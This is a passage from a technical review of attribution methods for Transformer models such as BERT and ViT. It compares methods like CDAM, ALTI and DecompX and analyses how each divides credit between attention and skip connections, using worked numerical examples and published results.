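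Subtraction changes the reference input from a vector of zeros to a real text, so the scores measure each token's importance relative to that text. If a negative reference text has the features 0.4, −0.8 and −1.6 in the first layer of the example, the scores without the attention factor are 0.84 for [CLS], 0.50 for "good" and 0 for "dull". They add up to 1.34, the difference between the logits of the two texts (0.94 and −0.40). "Good" gains importance because the reference has a negative word in its place. "Dull" drops to zero because the reference has the same feature there, even though "dull" lowers the logit.

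Han and colleagues use 30 reference texts per class, because with only one the result would depend on whichever word was in each position. They compute one map per reference, then run a deletion test on every map, removing its top-scored tokens one by one and recording the average fall in the class's probability. The final explanation is the average of the maps that score at least one standard deviation above the mean on this test.

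Experiments compared Contrast-CAT with 11 other methods, including CAT, AttCAT and Transformer Attribution, using BERT on Amazon, Yelp, SST-2 and IMDB. When the highest-scored tokens were removed first, Contrast-CAT's AOPC was on average 1.30 times that of the second-best method, and its log-odds score was 2.25 times as large. When the lowest-scored tokens were removed first, the average improvements were 1.34 times for AOPC and 1.03 times for log-odds.

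These gains come partly from how the filter selects maps. It selects them for each text by how well they do in a deletion test, and the evaluation is another deletion test on the same text and model. The competing methods had only one map each, so there was nothing to select from. The filter also requires a lot of computation, since testing 30 maps on a text of 100 tokens could take up to 3,000 additional runs of the model.

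Comparing different references gives better evidence for the subtraction itself. Results were best with references from other classes, worst with references from the same class as the explained text, and in between with randomly chosen texts. If subtraction removed only noise, the class of the reference should not matter. The experiments, like those in the original AttCAT paper, did not compare against GAE.

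### CDAM for vision models

Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, avoid the vanishing gradient by moving back one step. Their method, CDAM, uses the features that enter the last attention layer instead of those that leave the last block. At that point, image patches can still influence [CLS]. With $T_i$ for the normalized features of patch i, the score is

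$$S_{i,c} = \sum_k T_{i,k}\, \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial T_{i,k}}$$

CDAM doesn't multiply by attention explicitly, but attention is already part of the gradient. A patch can reach [CLS] in the last layer only through its value or its key, and both effects are proportional to the attention that [CLS] pays to the patch. If the attention weights stay fixed and the values have no bias, the score for one head is

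$$S_{i,c} = \alpha_{\text{CLS},i}\; \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial o_{\text{CLS}}} \cdot v_i$$

The CDAM score is the product of an attention weight and its gradient from the previous section, with the sign kept. Patches with zero attention therefore also have zero CDAM scores, as Brocki and colleagues observed in their heatmaps. In the one-layer example, CDAM gives 0.2, 0.5 and −0.6. Unlike AttCAT, it uses each attention weight once and in the right layer.

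Brocki and colleagues report that gradients with respect to the normalized features worked far better than gradients with respect to the features before normalization. This is because layer normalization returns the same output if its input doubles in size, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Scaling up a patch's features before the last block's first normalization therefore has almost no effect on the logit. Gradient times input measures the effect of this scaling, so it is practically zero for every patch. AttCAT would have the same problem in a pre-norm model such as ViT, where a normalization stands between the last block and the classifier, and even the last-layer score of [CLS] would be practically zero.

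Two variants of CDAM average over several versions of the features. Smooth CDAM adds random noise to the features 50 times, and Integrated CDAM takes 50 steps from zero to the actual features, as integrated gradients do. Another version replaces the class logit with the similarity between the image's [CLS] features and the average [CLS] features of a few example images. This version needs no classifier for the concept. With 10 pictures of stripes as examples, the map highlighted the body of a zebra but not that of a cheetah.

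For their main test, Brocki and colleagues used a small ViT with 8-by-8-pixel patches and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, which reached 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet. They selected 1,000 photographs that contain several kinds of objects and blurred the pixels in order of their scores. Fidelity is the area between two curves of the logit, one from blurring the least important pixels first and the other from blurring the most important first. Box sensitivity measures how well the summed scores in a random square match the change in the logit when that square is blurred. To test class discrimination, they repeated both measurements with the map for another object in the same photograph and subtracted the results.

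| Method | Fidelity | Box sensitivity | Class difference, fidelity | Class difference, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map, last layer | 393 | 4.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Gradient times input | 439 | 3.5 | 433 | 3.4 |
| Grad-CAM for ViT | 643 | 8.6 | 681 | 9.4 |
| GAE | 643 | 10.0 | 293 | 6.6 |
| CDAM | 632 | 12.2 | 739 | 14.6 |
| Integrated CDAM | 669 | 13.0 | 708 | 14.8 |
| Smooth CDAM | 827 | 12.4 | 823 | 13.4 |

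Plain CDAM had slightly lower fidelity than GAE but separated the classes much better. Its class difference of 739 is larger than its fidelity of 632, so the map for the wrong object had a fidelity of about −107. Blurring the pixels that supported the other object tended to help the class under test. GAE removes negative values, so it can't show evidence against a class, which may partly explain its lower class difference.

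Brocki and colleagues also see an advantage for CDAM in that 88% of its scores were at most 5% of the maximum, compared with 48% for GAE. This comparison favors signed methods because it treats every negative score as small, even one that indicates strong evidence against the class.

CDAM explains only the last block and the classifier. By then, a patch's features have passed through all earlier blocks and may contain information from elsewhere in the image, just as the position of "good" contained information from "dull". On 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, CDAM lost most of its advantage. GAE had the highest fidelity of all methods, and Integrated CDAM's box sensitivity was only slightly higher than GAE's (12.9 versus 12.7).

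## How much of the information passes through skip connections?

Rollout sets the skip connection's share of each layer's weight at half by assumption, but the finding that motivated AttCAT was a share of about three quarters. The share can be measured by comparing the sizes of the vectors that a block adds together or by following gradients back along separate paths. These methods measure different things, but in BERT both give the skip connection a share well above half.

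### Splitting a block's output by token

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended their earlier measure, the length of the weighted value vector, to the whole attention block. In BERT this block consists of attention, the skip connection and the normalization that follows. Before the normalization, token i's features are a plain sum:

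$$u_i = h_i + \sum_j z_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} = \sum_{\text{heads}} \alpha_{ij}\, f(h_j)$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what token j supplies through all heads together. Normalization subtracts the mean of the components, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. It then divides by a single number, the standard deviation σ of the complete sum. Each part can therefore go through the normalization separately:

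$$\text{LN}(u_i) = g(h_i) + \sum_j g(z_{ij}) + \beta, \qquad g(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z - \mu(z)}{\sigma(u_i)}$$

The parts add up exactly to the block's output. But the formula uses the attention weights and σ that the model computed for this particular input, and both would change if a token changed. The formula therefore shows what the output consists of, but not what it would be without a given token.

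Kobayashi and colleagues then group the parts into what token i takes from its context and what it keeps of its own:

$$c_i = \sum_{j \neq i} g(z_{ij}), \qquad p_i = g(h_i) + g(z_{ii}), \qquad r_i = \frac{\lVert c_i \rVert}{\lVert c_i \rVert + \lVert p_i \rVert}$$

They call $r_i$ the context-mixing ratio. The preserved part $p_i$ includes the token's attention to itself, so $1 - r_i$ differs slightly from the skip connection's share.

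In the one-layer example with "good" and "dull", [CLS] keeps 1 through the skip connection and 0.2 through attention to itself. It receives 0.5 from "good" and −0.6 from "dull", which nearly cancel. The norm of their sum is 0.1, so the mixing ratio is 0.1/(0.1 + 1.2), or 8%. Adding their absolute sizes instead gives 1.1/(1.1 + 1.2), or 48%. The 8% ratio describes how little the context moved [CLS] overall, but it is a poor guide to the importance of the two words, since removing either one changes the output by at least 0.5. The published ratios add the vectors first, which can never give a higher ratio than counting each token's vector separately.

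### The ratio in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues computed the ratio at every layer for every token in 992 Wikipedia passages and compared it with the ratios implied by narrower measures. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT with a different training procedure.

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weighted value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
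| Attention weights, with half for the skip connection | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weighted value vectors and skip connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

If we consider only the attention weights, a token's new features seem to come almost entirely from other tokens. Rollout halves the other tokens' share by construction, because it gives the skip connection and attention equal weight. Measured with the actual vectors, that share is less than a fifth, mainly because the attention output is much shorter than the feature vector the model adds it to.

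Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons for the short output. The value and output matrices shrink a typical vector in BERT-base to about 0.88 times its length, and the largest attention weights tend to fall on tokens with short vectors, such as the separator. The first reason doesn't hold for every model. RoBERTa-base's matrices lengthen vectors by a factor of 1.30, but its mixing ratio is still lower than BERT's. Averaging vectors that point in different directions also produces a shorter vector, whether or not the matrices shrink them.

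The mean of 18.8% varies little with the type of text, staying between 18.3% and 18.8% on film reviews, sentence pairs and news. Across 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, the mean was 17.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4. It varies more with model size, from 37.3% in BERT-tiny, which has two layers, to 14.9% in BERT-large, which has 24. Individual tokens in BERT-base range from 1.3% to 61.3%. Early layers mix more than late ones on average, but masked words, which the model has to guess from context, reach 19% to 30% in the middle and later layers.

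[CLS] is the most important exception for attribution because it is the only token whose final features the classifier uses. In BERT-base, its mixing ratio peaks in one of the last two layers, and an average over all tokens gives little information about this token.

A low mixing ratio in each layer also adds up across layers. If the ratios were shares of information, as rollout treats them, a token that kept 81.2% of its own features in each of 12 layers would end with $0.812^{12}$, or about 8%, along the path that never leaves its position. This is a rough calculation, since vector lengths are not shares and information can leave a position and come back. But with a mixing ratio of 18.8%, the final features can still consist largely of context.

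### Expanding the gradient into paths

The second measurement starts from the derivative of one layer's features with respect to those of the layer before. If the block adds its output to an unchanged copy of its input, this derivative is $I + J_l$. The identity matrix I comes from the skip connection and $J_l$ from everything that block l adds. For two layers, the chain rule gives

$$(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2 J_1$$

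Each term is a route that takes either the skip connection or the block at every layer, so a model with L layers has $2^L$ terms, or 4,096 for 12 layers. In BERT, each normalization contributes a further factor.

In the two-layer version of the example, $J_1$ and $J_2$ are simply the attention matrix. Multiplying each term by the input features splits the exact contributions by route:

| Token | Skip connection in both layers | Attention in one layer | Attention in both layers | Total |
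|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| good | 0 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.38 |
| dull | 0 | −1.20 | −0.84 | −2.04 |

The zeros hold for any Transformer whose classifier reads only [CLS], because a skip connection never moves information from one position to another. A word therefore needs at least one attention step to have any effect. Most of what "good" contributes passes through a skip connection in one layer as well as through attention.

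Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, expand rollout the same way, using attention matrices instead of the derivatives. Of the 4,096 routes through 12 layers, 924 take six attention steps and only 12 take one. Rollout weights all routes equally, so those with many attention steps dominate its result. In Qwen2-1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, rollout put nearly all its weight on a few unimportant tokens, such as the marker at the start of the text, regardless of the text. Routes with a single attention step showed this problem least. Liang and colleagues suggest that the number of effective mixing steps is smaller than the number of layers, which fits the low mixing ratios in BERT.

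### Influence patterns

Each of the 4,096 routes still covers many combinations of tokens and heads. For a sentence of more than 10 words, BERT has at least $10^{11}$ individual paths, too many to rank one by one. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, therefore search for a few important ones. They define a pattern π as a list of points that a path must pass through in order, with any route allowed in between. Its influence is the sum over all the paths that fit, which the chain rule turns into a product of derivatives between neighboring points:

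$$\mathcal{I}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\, \prod_i \frac{\partial \pi_{i+1}}{\partial \pi_i} \right]$$

The average is over inputs x on the straight line from a [MASK] embedding to the actual word's embedding, as in integrated gradients. The last point is usually a difference between two logits, such as "is" minus "are".

The search begins with a pattern that contains only the input word and the output. It tries every token position after the first layer, keeps the one that preserves the most influence, then does the same for each later layer. Once it has a position for every layer, it goes through the layers again and picks either one attention head or the skip connection for each step.

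For the word "good" in the two-layer example, the total derivative is 1.38. Of this, 0.60 passes through the position of "good" after the first layer, 0.60 through [CLS] and 0.18 through "dull". If the search breaks the tie in favor of "good", the first step stays in place and uses the skip connection, which contributes more (1) than attention (0.2). The second step must use attention (0.5) to move to [CLS]. The pattern therefore has one skip step and one attention step, and carries 0.5 of the 1.38, or 36%.

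Lu and colleagues ran the search on grammatical agreement tasks with a six-layer BERT and on 220 short film-review sentences with BERT-base. Skip connections made up 75.4% of the chosen steps. In two sentences about a farmer or several farmers, for example, the noun's influence stayed at its own position through five skip connections along the chosen path, and reached the verb's position only through one attention head in the last layer.

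The search also favors the skip connection because it compares that connection with each head separately. If the skip connection carried 1 and each of eight heads carried 0.2, the search would select the skip connection even though the heads carried 1.6 in total.

Lu and colleagues tested the patterns by keeping those of all the words that favored the correct answer, setting everything else to zero and rerunning the model. Accuracy was 96% to 100% with patterns that specify only token positions, versus 52% to 60% with random patterns of the same size. It was 56% to 89% with patterns that also specify a head or skip connection for each step. When they replaced the skip connections on these paths with all the attention heads of the same layer, accuracy fell to roughly chance, so attention can't substitute for the skip connections.

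These accuracies overstate how well the patterns explain the model, because the search uses the correct answer and the test keeps only paths that favor it. On one task about "himself" and "herself", the reduced model was right 99% of the time, compared with 73% for the full model. The final paths also carry only 14% to 25% of the total gradient-based influence on the grammar tasks, and about 1% on film reviews, where the sentiment accuracy was 75.4%.

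### Two figures that measure different things

The preserved share of 81.2% and the skip share of 75.4% measure different quantities, so their closeness is a coincidence. The preserved share comes from the mixing ratio, which compares the lengths of vectors at every token, whether or not they affect the prediction. The skip share is based on counting steps along selected routes to one output, regardless of vector length.

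The mixing ratio and the patterns can each change without the other. If the feature of "dull" in the one-layer example were −6 instead of −2, the mixing ratio of [CLS] would rise from 8% to 52%, but all the derivatives and patterns would stay the same. A new classifier on top of the same BERT could change every pattern without affecting the mixing ratio.

Neither figure covers the whole model. Kobayashi and colleagues leave out the feed-forward network and the skip connection around it. Lu and colleagues include the feed-forward network in their derivatives but count only whether information passes through the attention heads or the skip connection beside them.

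### Larger and newer models

Both measurements come from BERT-type models with at most 24 layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, a text generator that normalizes before each attention or feed-forward step, mostly on 10 math problems. They divided the length of each step's output by the length of the features it is added to. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop indicates that the skip path dominates even more in the second half, although this is not a context-mixing ratio, because the attention output includes the token's own value.

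The placement of the normalization helps explain the drop. In a pre-norm model, features on the skip path grow with depth, which *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) also notes for models such as Pythia and Qwen. Later layers would therefore need ever larger outputs to have the same effect. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) adds that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages such outputs.

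A layer with a small output can still matter. When Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers, those in the second half were about as important for the current prediction as earlier ones. But skipping these later layers at earlier positions hardly affected what the model computed at later positions, except for some layers at the very top. Late layers appear to refine the prediction at their own position and pass little on to other tokens. A single skip share for the whole network would hide this difference between early and late layers.

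Some recent designs, including two described in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026), have no fixed skip connection. Hyper-Connections keep several parallel streams of features and learn how to mix them. Attention Residuals let a layer retrieve a learned, softmax-weighted blend of earlier layers' representations. The identity matrix in $I + J_l$ doesn't describe the skip path in these models, so neither a fixed half nor a share measured on BERT applies to them.

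### From one layer to the whole model

Decomposing one block's output shows which of the block's inputs it came from, but from the second layer on, those inputs already mix information from several tokens. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) puts the lengths of the tokens' vectors in each layer into a matrix and multiplies the matrices across layers, as rollout does. It extends the decomposition to the second skip connection and the second normalization but omits the feed-forward output, because the feed-forward network's nonlinearity prevents an exact split.

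Modarressi and colleagues compared the scores with the size of gradient times input on BERT. For film reviews, the rank correlation was 0.44 with weighted value vectors alone and 0.73 with the skip connection included. Adding the first normalization lowered it to −0.21, and adding the second raised it to 0.77. So the decomposition behind the 18.8% figure gave the lowest of the four correlations when multiplied across layers. They found that a few components have extreme weights in both normalizations, with opposite effects that partly cancel. Gradient times input isn't ground truth, but the change from 0.73 to −0.21 suggests that vector length is a fragile measure.

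ALTI, the method proposed in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, replaces length with closeness to the block's output. If $T_{ij}$ is token j's vector in the sum, including the skip connection when j = i, and $y_i$ is the output, the contribution is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ij} \rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ik} \rVert_1\right)}$$

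The subscript 1 means the distance sums absolute differences, which makes it less sensitive to a few extreme components than the usual Euclidean distance. ALTI then multiplies the contribution matrices across layers.

In the one-layer example, the vectors are 1.2, 0.5 and −0.6 and the output is 1.1. Their distances from the output are 0.1, 0.6 and 1.7, so ALTI gives [CLS] 67%, "good" 33% and "dull" 0%. Relative lengths would give 52%, 22% and 26%. ALTI discards "dull" because its vector points away from the output, just as GAE discards negative products.

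ALTI nevertheless did better in deletion tests. On film reviews with BERT, removing its top tokens lowered the predicted probability by 0.317 on average, compared with 0.223 for integrated gradients, 0.174 for GlobEnc and 0.074 for rollout. Most of the gain came from measuring closeness rather than vector length. ALTI still scored 0.300 with Euclidean distance, whereas vector lengths scored 0.134. Including the second normalization made almost no difference to ALTI, so GlobEnc's problem is probably how it measures the vectors.

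*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) avoids the decomposition with Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the other tokens' features change after the whole block, including the feed-forward network. It too relies on rollout for scores that cover the whole model.

### Keeping the vectors

Multiplying one number per pair of tokens across layers loses information even if each layer's numbers are right. In the two-layer example, the position of "good" has a feature of 0.2 after the first layer, which is the sum of 0.2 from [CLS], 1.2 from "good" and −1.2 from "dull". The second layer passes half of this feature to [CLS]. A method based on lengths measures this contribution as 0.1 and assigns 46% of it, or 0.046, to "good". The word actually contributes half of 1.2, or 0.60, along this route.

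*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) solves this by carrying the separate vectors through the network. Every position keeps one vector per input token, and each layer transforms all of them. In the example, this yields the exact contributions of 1.60, 1.38 and −2.04.

The feed-forward network needs an approximation, because applying a nonlinear function to each part and adding the results doesn't give the function of the sum. DecompX replaces the activation function, separately for each component, with a straight line through zero and the actual point:

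$$f_{\text{act}}(\zeta) = \theta\, \zeta, \qquad \theta = \frac{f_{\text{act}}(\zeta)}{\zeta}$$

DecompX multiplies every token's part of ζ by the same θ, so the parts still add up to the true output. It also divides the bias terms among the tokens, in proportion to the absolute dot product of each token's vector with the bias. Finally, it passes the vectors of [CLS] through the classifier, which gives each token a signed score for each class. The scores for a class add up to its logit.

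This completeness doesn't make the split unique or causal. Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and −4 to a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs. The sum is −1, so θ is zero and neither token gets credit, although the unit would output 3 without the second token. Apart from the biases, the scores equal gradient times input in a model whose attention weights, normalization scales and values of θ stay constant.

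Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT by replacing the highest-scored tokens with [MASK]. The table shows the average drop in the probability of the predicted class (AOPC, higher is better) on film reviews, sentence pairs, question–answer pairs and hate speech.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
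| Gradient times input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX leads by a large margin, but the comparison favors it because it is the only method in the table with signed scores. The gradient methods used the length of each token's vector, which drops the sign. They can therefore rank a word such as "dull" among the most important in a positive review, even though masking it raises the probability instead of lowering it. The results don't show how far DecompX would beat ordinary signed gradient times input.

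An ablation gives cleaner evidence for carrying vectors. Modarressi and colleagues removed the classifier, the feed-forward network and the biases from DecompX, and replaced its final vectors with their lengths so that its scores were unsigned, like GlobEnc's. This stripped-down version still did better than GlobEnc, even when they added the feed-forward network to GlobEnc.

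## How can a method divide credit between attention and the skip connection?

DecompX keeps each token's vectors apart all the way to the classifier, so it never has to decide how much credit attention and the skip connection deserve. Most other methods pass a single number per pair of tokens from layer to layer. They need a rule for how much of a token's score stays with that token and how much goes to the tokens it attended to. The rules in use fall into four groups:

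| Rule | Formula for one layer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed half | $\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 I$ | rollout |
| Added identity | $I + \bar A$ | Transformer Attribution, GAE |
| Proportional split | $R^u = \frac{u}{u+v} R, \quad R^v = \frac{v}{u+v} R$ | LRP |
| Share computed from the input | $\alpha I + (1-\alpha) A$ | rollout with measured shares |

Here A is an attention matrix, $\bar A$ is a gradient-weighted one, and R is the relevance that LRP divides between the skip branch u and the attention branch v.

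### The fixed half

In a one-layer model, the skip connection's share has no effect on the order of the words. It shrinks or enlarges all of [CLS]'s attention weights together, so "good" stays above "dull". With more layers, the share also determines how much the routes with several attention steps count. If the skip connection has a share s in each of two layers with the same attention matrix, rollout becomes

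$$\left(sI + (1-s)A\right)^2 = s^2 I + 2s(1-s)\,A + (1-s)^2 A^2$$

In the two-layer example, one attention step gives "good" more weight than "dull" (0.5 to 0.3), but two steps give "dull" slightly more (0.42 to 0.38). "Dull" therefore ranks first when the skip connection gets no share of the credit. "Good" ranks first once that share exceeds about 9%. It scores 35% higher than "dull" at a share of 50%, and 55% higher at 80%.

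When Modarressi and colleagues developed GlobEnc, they tested rollout's fixed half on BERT. They replaced it with the context-mixing ratio $\hat r_i$, which they computed for every token from the lengths of its vectors:

$$\hat A_{ij} = \hat r_i\, A'_{ij} + (1 - \hat r_i)\, I_{ij}$$

$A'$ is the attention matrix with its diagonal set to zero and its rows rescaled to sum to 1. The diagonal is removed because the ratio already counts a token's attention to itself as preserved information. They made the same comparison for weighted value vectors, where the computed version adds the skip connection's vector before measuring the length. The table shows the rank correlation between the resulting scores and the size of gradient times input.

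| Scores multiplied across layers | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, no skip connection | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, fixed half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, computed share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Value vectors, no skip connection | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Value vectors, fixed half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Value vectors, actual skip vector | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

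A fixed, even split between attention and the skip connection was hardly better than ignoring the skip connection, and on SST-2 it made the attention weights perform worse. Computing the split did better than fixing it in all six comparisons, by 0.18 to 0.43. Little else changes between the rows, so the difference comes mainly from how the credit is divided. The test's weakness is that it measures the methods against an unsigned gradient score.

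### The added identity depends on the unit of the output

For raw attention, I + A is twice the rollout matrix, so adding the identity ranks the tokens exactly as giving the skip connection a fixed weight of one half does. But the rows of a gradient-weighted map have no fixed sum, because their size depends on the gradient, which depends on the units of the model's output.

Multiplying all of a model's logits by 10 doesn't change which class it chooses for any input, but it makes each gradient 10 times as large. GAE's layer matrix changes from $I + \bar A$ to $I + 10\bar A$, so the skip connection loses most of its relative weight. The table shows the effect on the GAE scores for the positive class in the two-layer example. "Dull" scores zero throughout.

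| Logit multiplied by | [CLS] | good | Part of the score of "good" from two attention steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.07 | 2% |
| 1 | 1.52 | 0.84 | 17% |
| 10 | 11.88 | 21.20 | 67% |

"Good" goes from far below [CLS] to well above it, although the model's reasoning has not changed. The ranking of two words can also flip. Suppose one word gets 0.30 from single attention steps and 0.01 from pairs of steps, while another gets 0.20 and 0.05. The first word has the higher total, 0.31 to 0.25. When the logit grows tenfold, the contributions from single steps grow tenfold but those from pairs grow a hundredfold, so the second word now has the higher total, 7 to 4.

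The last column of the table follows from multiplying out the layers:

$$(I + \bar A_L)\cdots(I + \bar A_1) = I + \sum_l \bar A_l + \sum_{l > m} \bar A_l \bar A_m + \dots$$

If the entries of the maps are small, products of two or more maps are much smaller, so the result is close to the identity plus the sum of the maps. GAE then does almost the same thing as FocusViT, which adds up its layers by design.

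The same problem can arise in a model that hasn't been rescaled. Some methods take the gradient of a probability instead of a logit. With a single logit and a logistic output, this multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p), which is 0.19 in the one-layer example and 0.01 when p is 0.99. Averaging over heads has a similar effect. If 12 heads each raise the logit by 0.1, attention raises it by 1.2 in total, but the value in the averaged map is only 0.1, while the identity matrix keeps its full weight.

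### Splitting relevance in proportion

When LRP reaches an addition, it divides the relevance of each component in proportion to what the two branches supplied:

$$R_i^u = \frac{u_i}{u_i + v_i}\, R_i, \qquad R_i^v = \frac{v_i}{u_i + v_i}\, R_i$$

In the one-layer example, the skip connection adds 1 and attention adds 0.1. If the starting relevance is the logit of 1.1, each gets relevance equal to the amount it added.

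The rule becomes unstable when the branches have opposite signs and nearly cancel. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* illustrates this with $u_i = e^a$, $v_i = 1 - e^a$ and $R_i = 1$. The two terms sum to 1, so their relevances are

$$R_i^u = e^a, \qquad R_i^v = 1 - e^a$$

For a = 5, these are 148.4 and −147.4. They still sum to 1, as LRP requires, but their magnitudes grow without limit as a increases.

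These large numbers are arithmetically correct, since removing either branch would change the sum by almost 150. They become a problem if a later step sets negative values to zero, because that step would keep the 148.4 and discard the −147.4 that offset it.

Transformer Attribution therefore rescales each branch according to its total relevance:

$$\bar R_j^u = R_j^u \cdot \frac{\left|\sum_k R_k^u\right|}{\left|\sum_k R_k^u\right| + \left|\sum_k R_k^v\right|} \cdot \frac{\sum_i R_i}{\sum_k R_k^u}$$

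The formula for v is the same with u and v exchanged. If both totals are positive, as with 1.0 and 0.1, nothing changes. If they have opposite signs, both branches shrink by the same factor and, assuming the overall relevance is positive, the branch with the negative total also changes sign. The exploding pair becomes 0.502 and 0.498.

The normalized rule can reverse the sign of attention's contribution. Suppose the feature of "dull" is −3 instead of −2. Attention then lowers the logit by 0.2, to 0.8. The plain rule gives the skip connection 1.0 and attention −0.2, but the normalized rule gives them 0.67 and 0.13, so attention appears to support the class it worked against. The reversal also makes relevance times gradient negative for both "good" and "dull", so Transformer Attribution would give both words a score of zero for the positive class. In a real model, the totals cover all tokens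 and features, and it is unclear how often a total is negative.

The normalization also limits only the totals, not the individual values. If a second component has the same two numbers swapped, with $1 - e^a$ in the skip branch and $e^a$ in the attention branch, each branch totals 1. The factor is then 1, so the values 148.4 and −147.4 remain.

Transformer Attribution accounts for the skip connection twice. The LRP split first determines how much relevance reaches the attention map. The method then adds a full identity matrix to that map, regardless of how much relevance the skip connection received. According to the paper, the identity matrix avoids "self inhibition" of the tokens. None of the paper's three ablations removes the identity matrix or the normalization, so its good results are not evidence that either one helps.

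### Other splits for LRP

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, avoid the explosion by using absolute values:

$$R_i^u = \frac{|u_i|}{|u_i| + |v_i|}\, R_i, \qquad R_i^v = \frac{|v_i|}{|u_i| + |v_i|}\, R_i$$

For each component, this rule gives every branch a share between zero and the whole. For a single component, it gives the same result as Transformer Attribution's normalization, so it also gives positive credit to a branch that lowered the output.

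The absolute-value rule was designed for ResNet, a convolutional image model with skip connections. An ablation compared the rule with an equal split, and also examined sending all the relevance through the block when the skip connection is a plain copy. The reported results favored the absolute-value rule and the use of skip connections. Neither finding has been tested on Transformers, whose features behave differently.

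*A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) still uses the equal split, giving each input of an addition the same relevance. In the one-layer example, this would give attention 0.55 of the 1.1, more than five times what it contributed.

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) reports visible artifacts in ResNet explanations when the contributions from the two paths differ in size, and normalizes both before adding them. This may produce cleaner images, but it also hides any real difference in size, such as the one the vector lengths in BERT suggest.

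### Weighted relevance accumulation

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, changed GAE so that each layer has its own skip share:

$$R \leftarrow \alpha R + (1-\alpha)\, \bar A R$$

They rescale the rows of $\bar A$ to sum to 1. This removes the dependence on the size of the gradient, but also any information about how much attention mattered in that layer. The share α has to supply it. To compute α, they apply gradient times input to the features Y that enter the attention step and to the attention output Y′:

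$$\alpha = \text{avg}\left( \frac{(\nabla Y \odot Y)^+}{(\nabla Y \odot Y)^+ + (\nabla Y' \odot Y')^+} \right)$$

The average runs over all tokens and components. Multiplying the logit by 10 multiplies every term in the fraction by 10, so α stays the same.

At the [CLS] position in the one-layer example, the two terms are 1.2 and 0.1, and the ratio is 0.92. The skip connection's true share is 1/1.1, or 0.91. The ratio is slightly too high because Y feeds both branches, so the gradient of Y includes the effect of [CLS] attending to itself. The error would be larger in a layer where [CLS] attends mostly to itself.

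The average causes a more serious problem in a classifier that reads only [CLS]. In the last layer, the gradient of the attention output is zero at all other positions, so the ratio there is 1 wherever the first term is positive and undefined (0/0) elsewhere. Averaging over hundreds of tokens would bring α close to 1, and the method would give almost no weight to the last attention step even if [CLS] depended on it heavily. Using only the ratio at [CLS] would avoid this.

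The printed formula for models with two kinds of input also leaves out the positive part. Its denominator can then be close to zero, which brings back the instability of LRP.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on visual question answering with 10,000 held-out examples. Their model adds a small Transformer on top of frozen image and text encoders from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. In the ablation, they compared the computed share with a fixed α of 0.5 by masking words in order of their scores. The computed share did better whether they masked the highest-scored or the lowest-scored words first. This comparison isolates the effect of the skip rule, but they present the result only as curves and only for text.

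The comparison with other methods is less clear. The reported results show an advantage over rollout when masking image patches and over GAE when masking words, but no consistent lead over both. The ablation also doesn't show that a computed share is better than the identity matrix GAE adds, because it compared the computed share with the fixed half.

### TokenTM: length and direction

In *Token Transformation Matters*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024) object that GAE weights the skip connection and attention equally, regardless of how the token vectors are transformed. Their method, TokenTM, measures how much the value and output matrices change a token. If $f(h_j)$ is the transformed token, the skip connection contributes a vector of length $\lVert h_j \rVert$ and attention contributes one of length $\alpha_{ij} \lVert f(h_j) \rVert$. Dividing both lengths by $\lVert h_j \rVert$ gives the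 identity matrix for the skip connection and, for attention, the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ scaled by $\lVert f(h_j) \rVert / \lVert h_j \rVert$.

This division loses no information because the product over layers starts from a diagonal matrix of the input tokens' lengths, so the entries are lengths again after the first layer.

The second factor measures direction. It is larger for tokens that point in nearly the same direction before and after the transformation:

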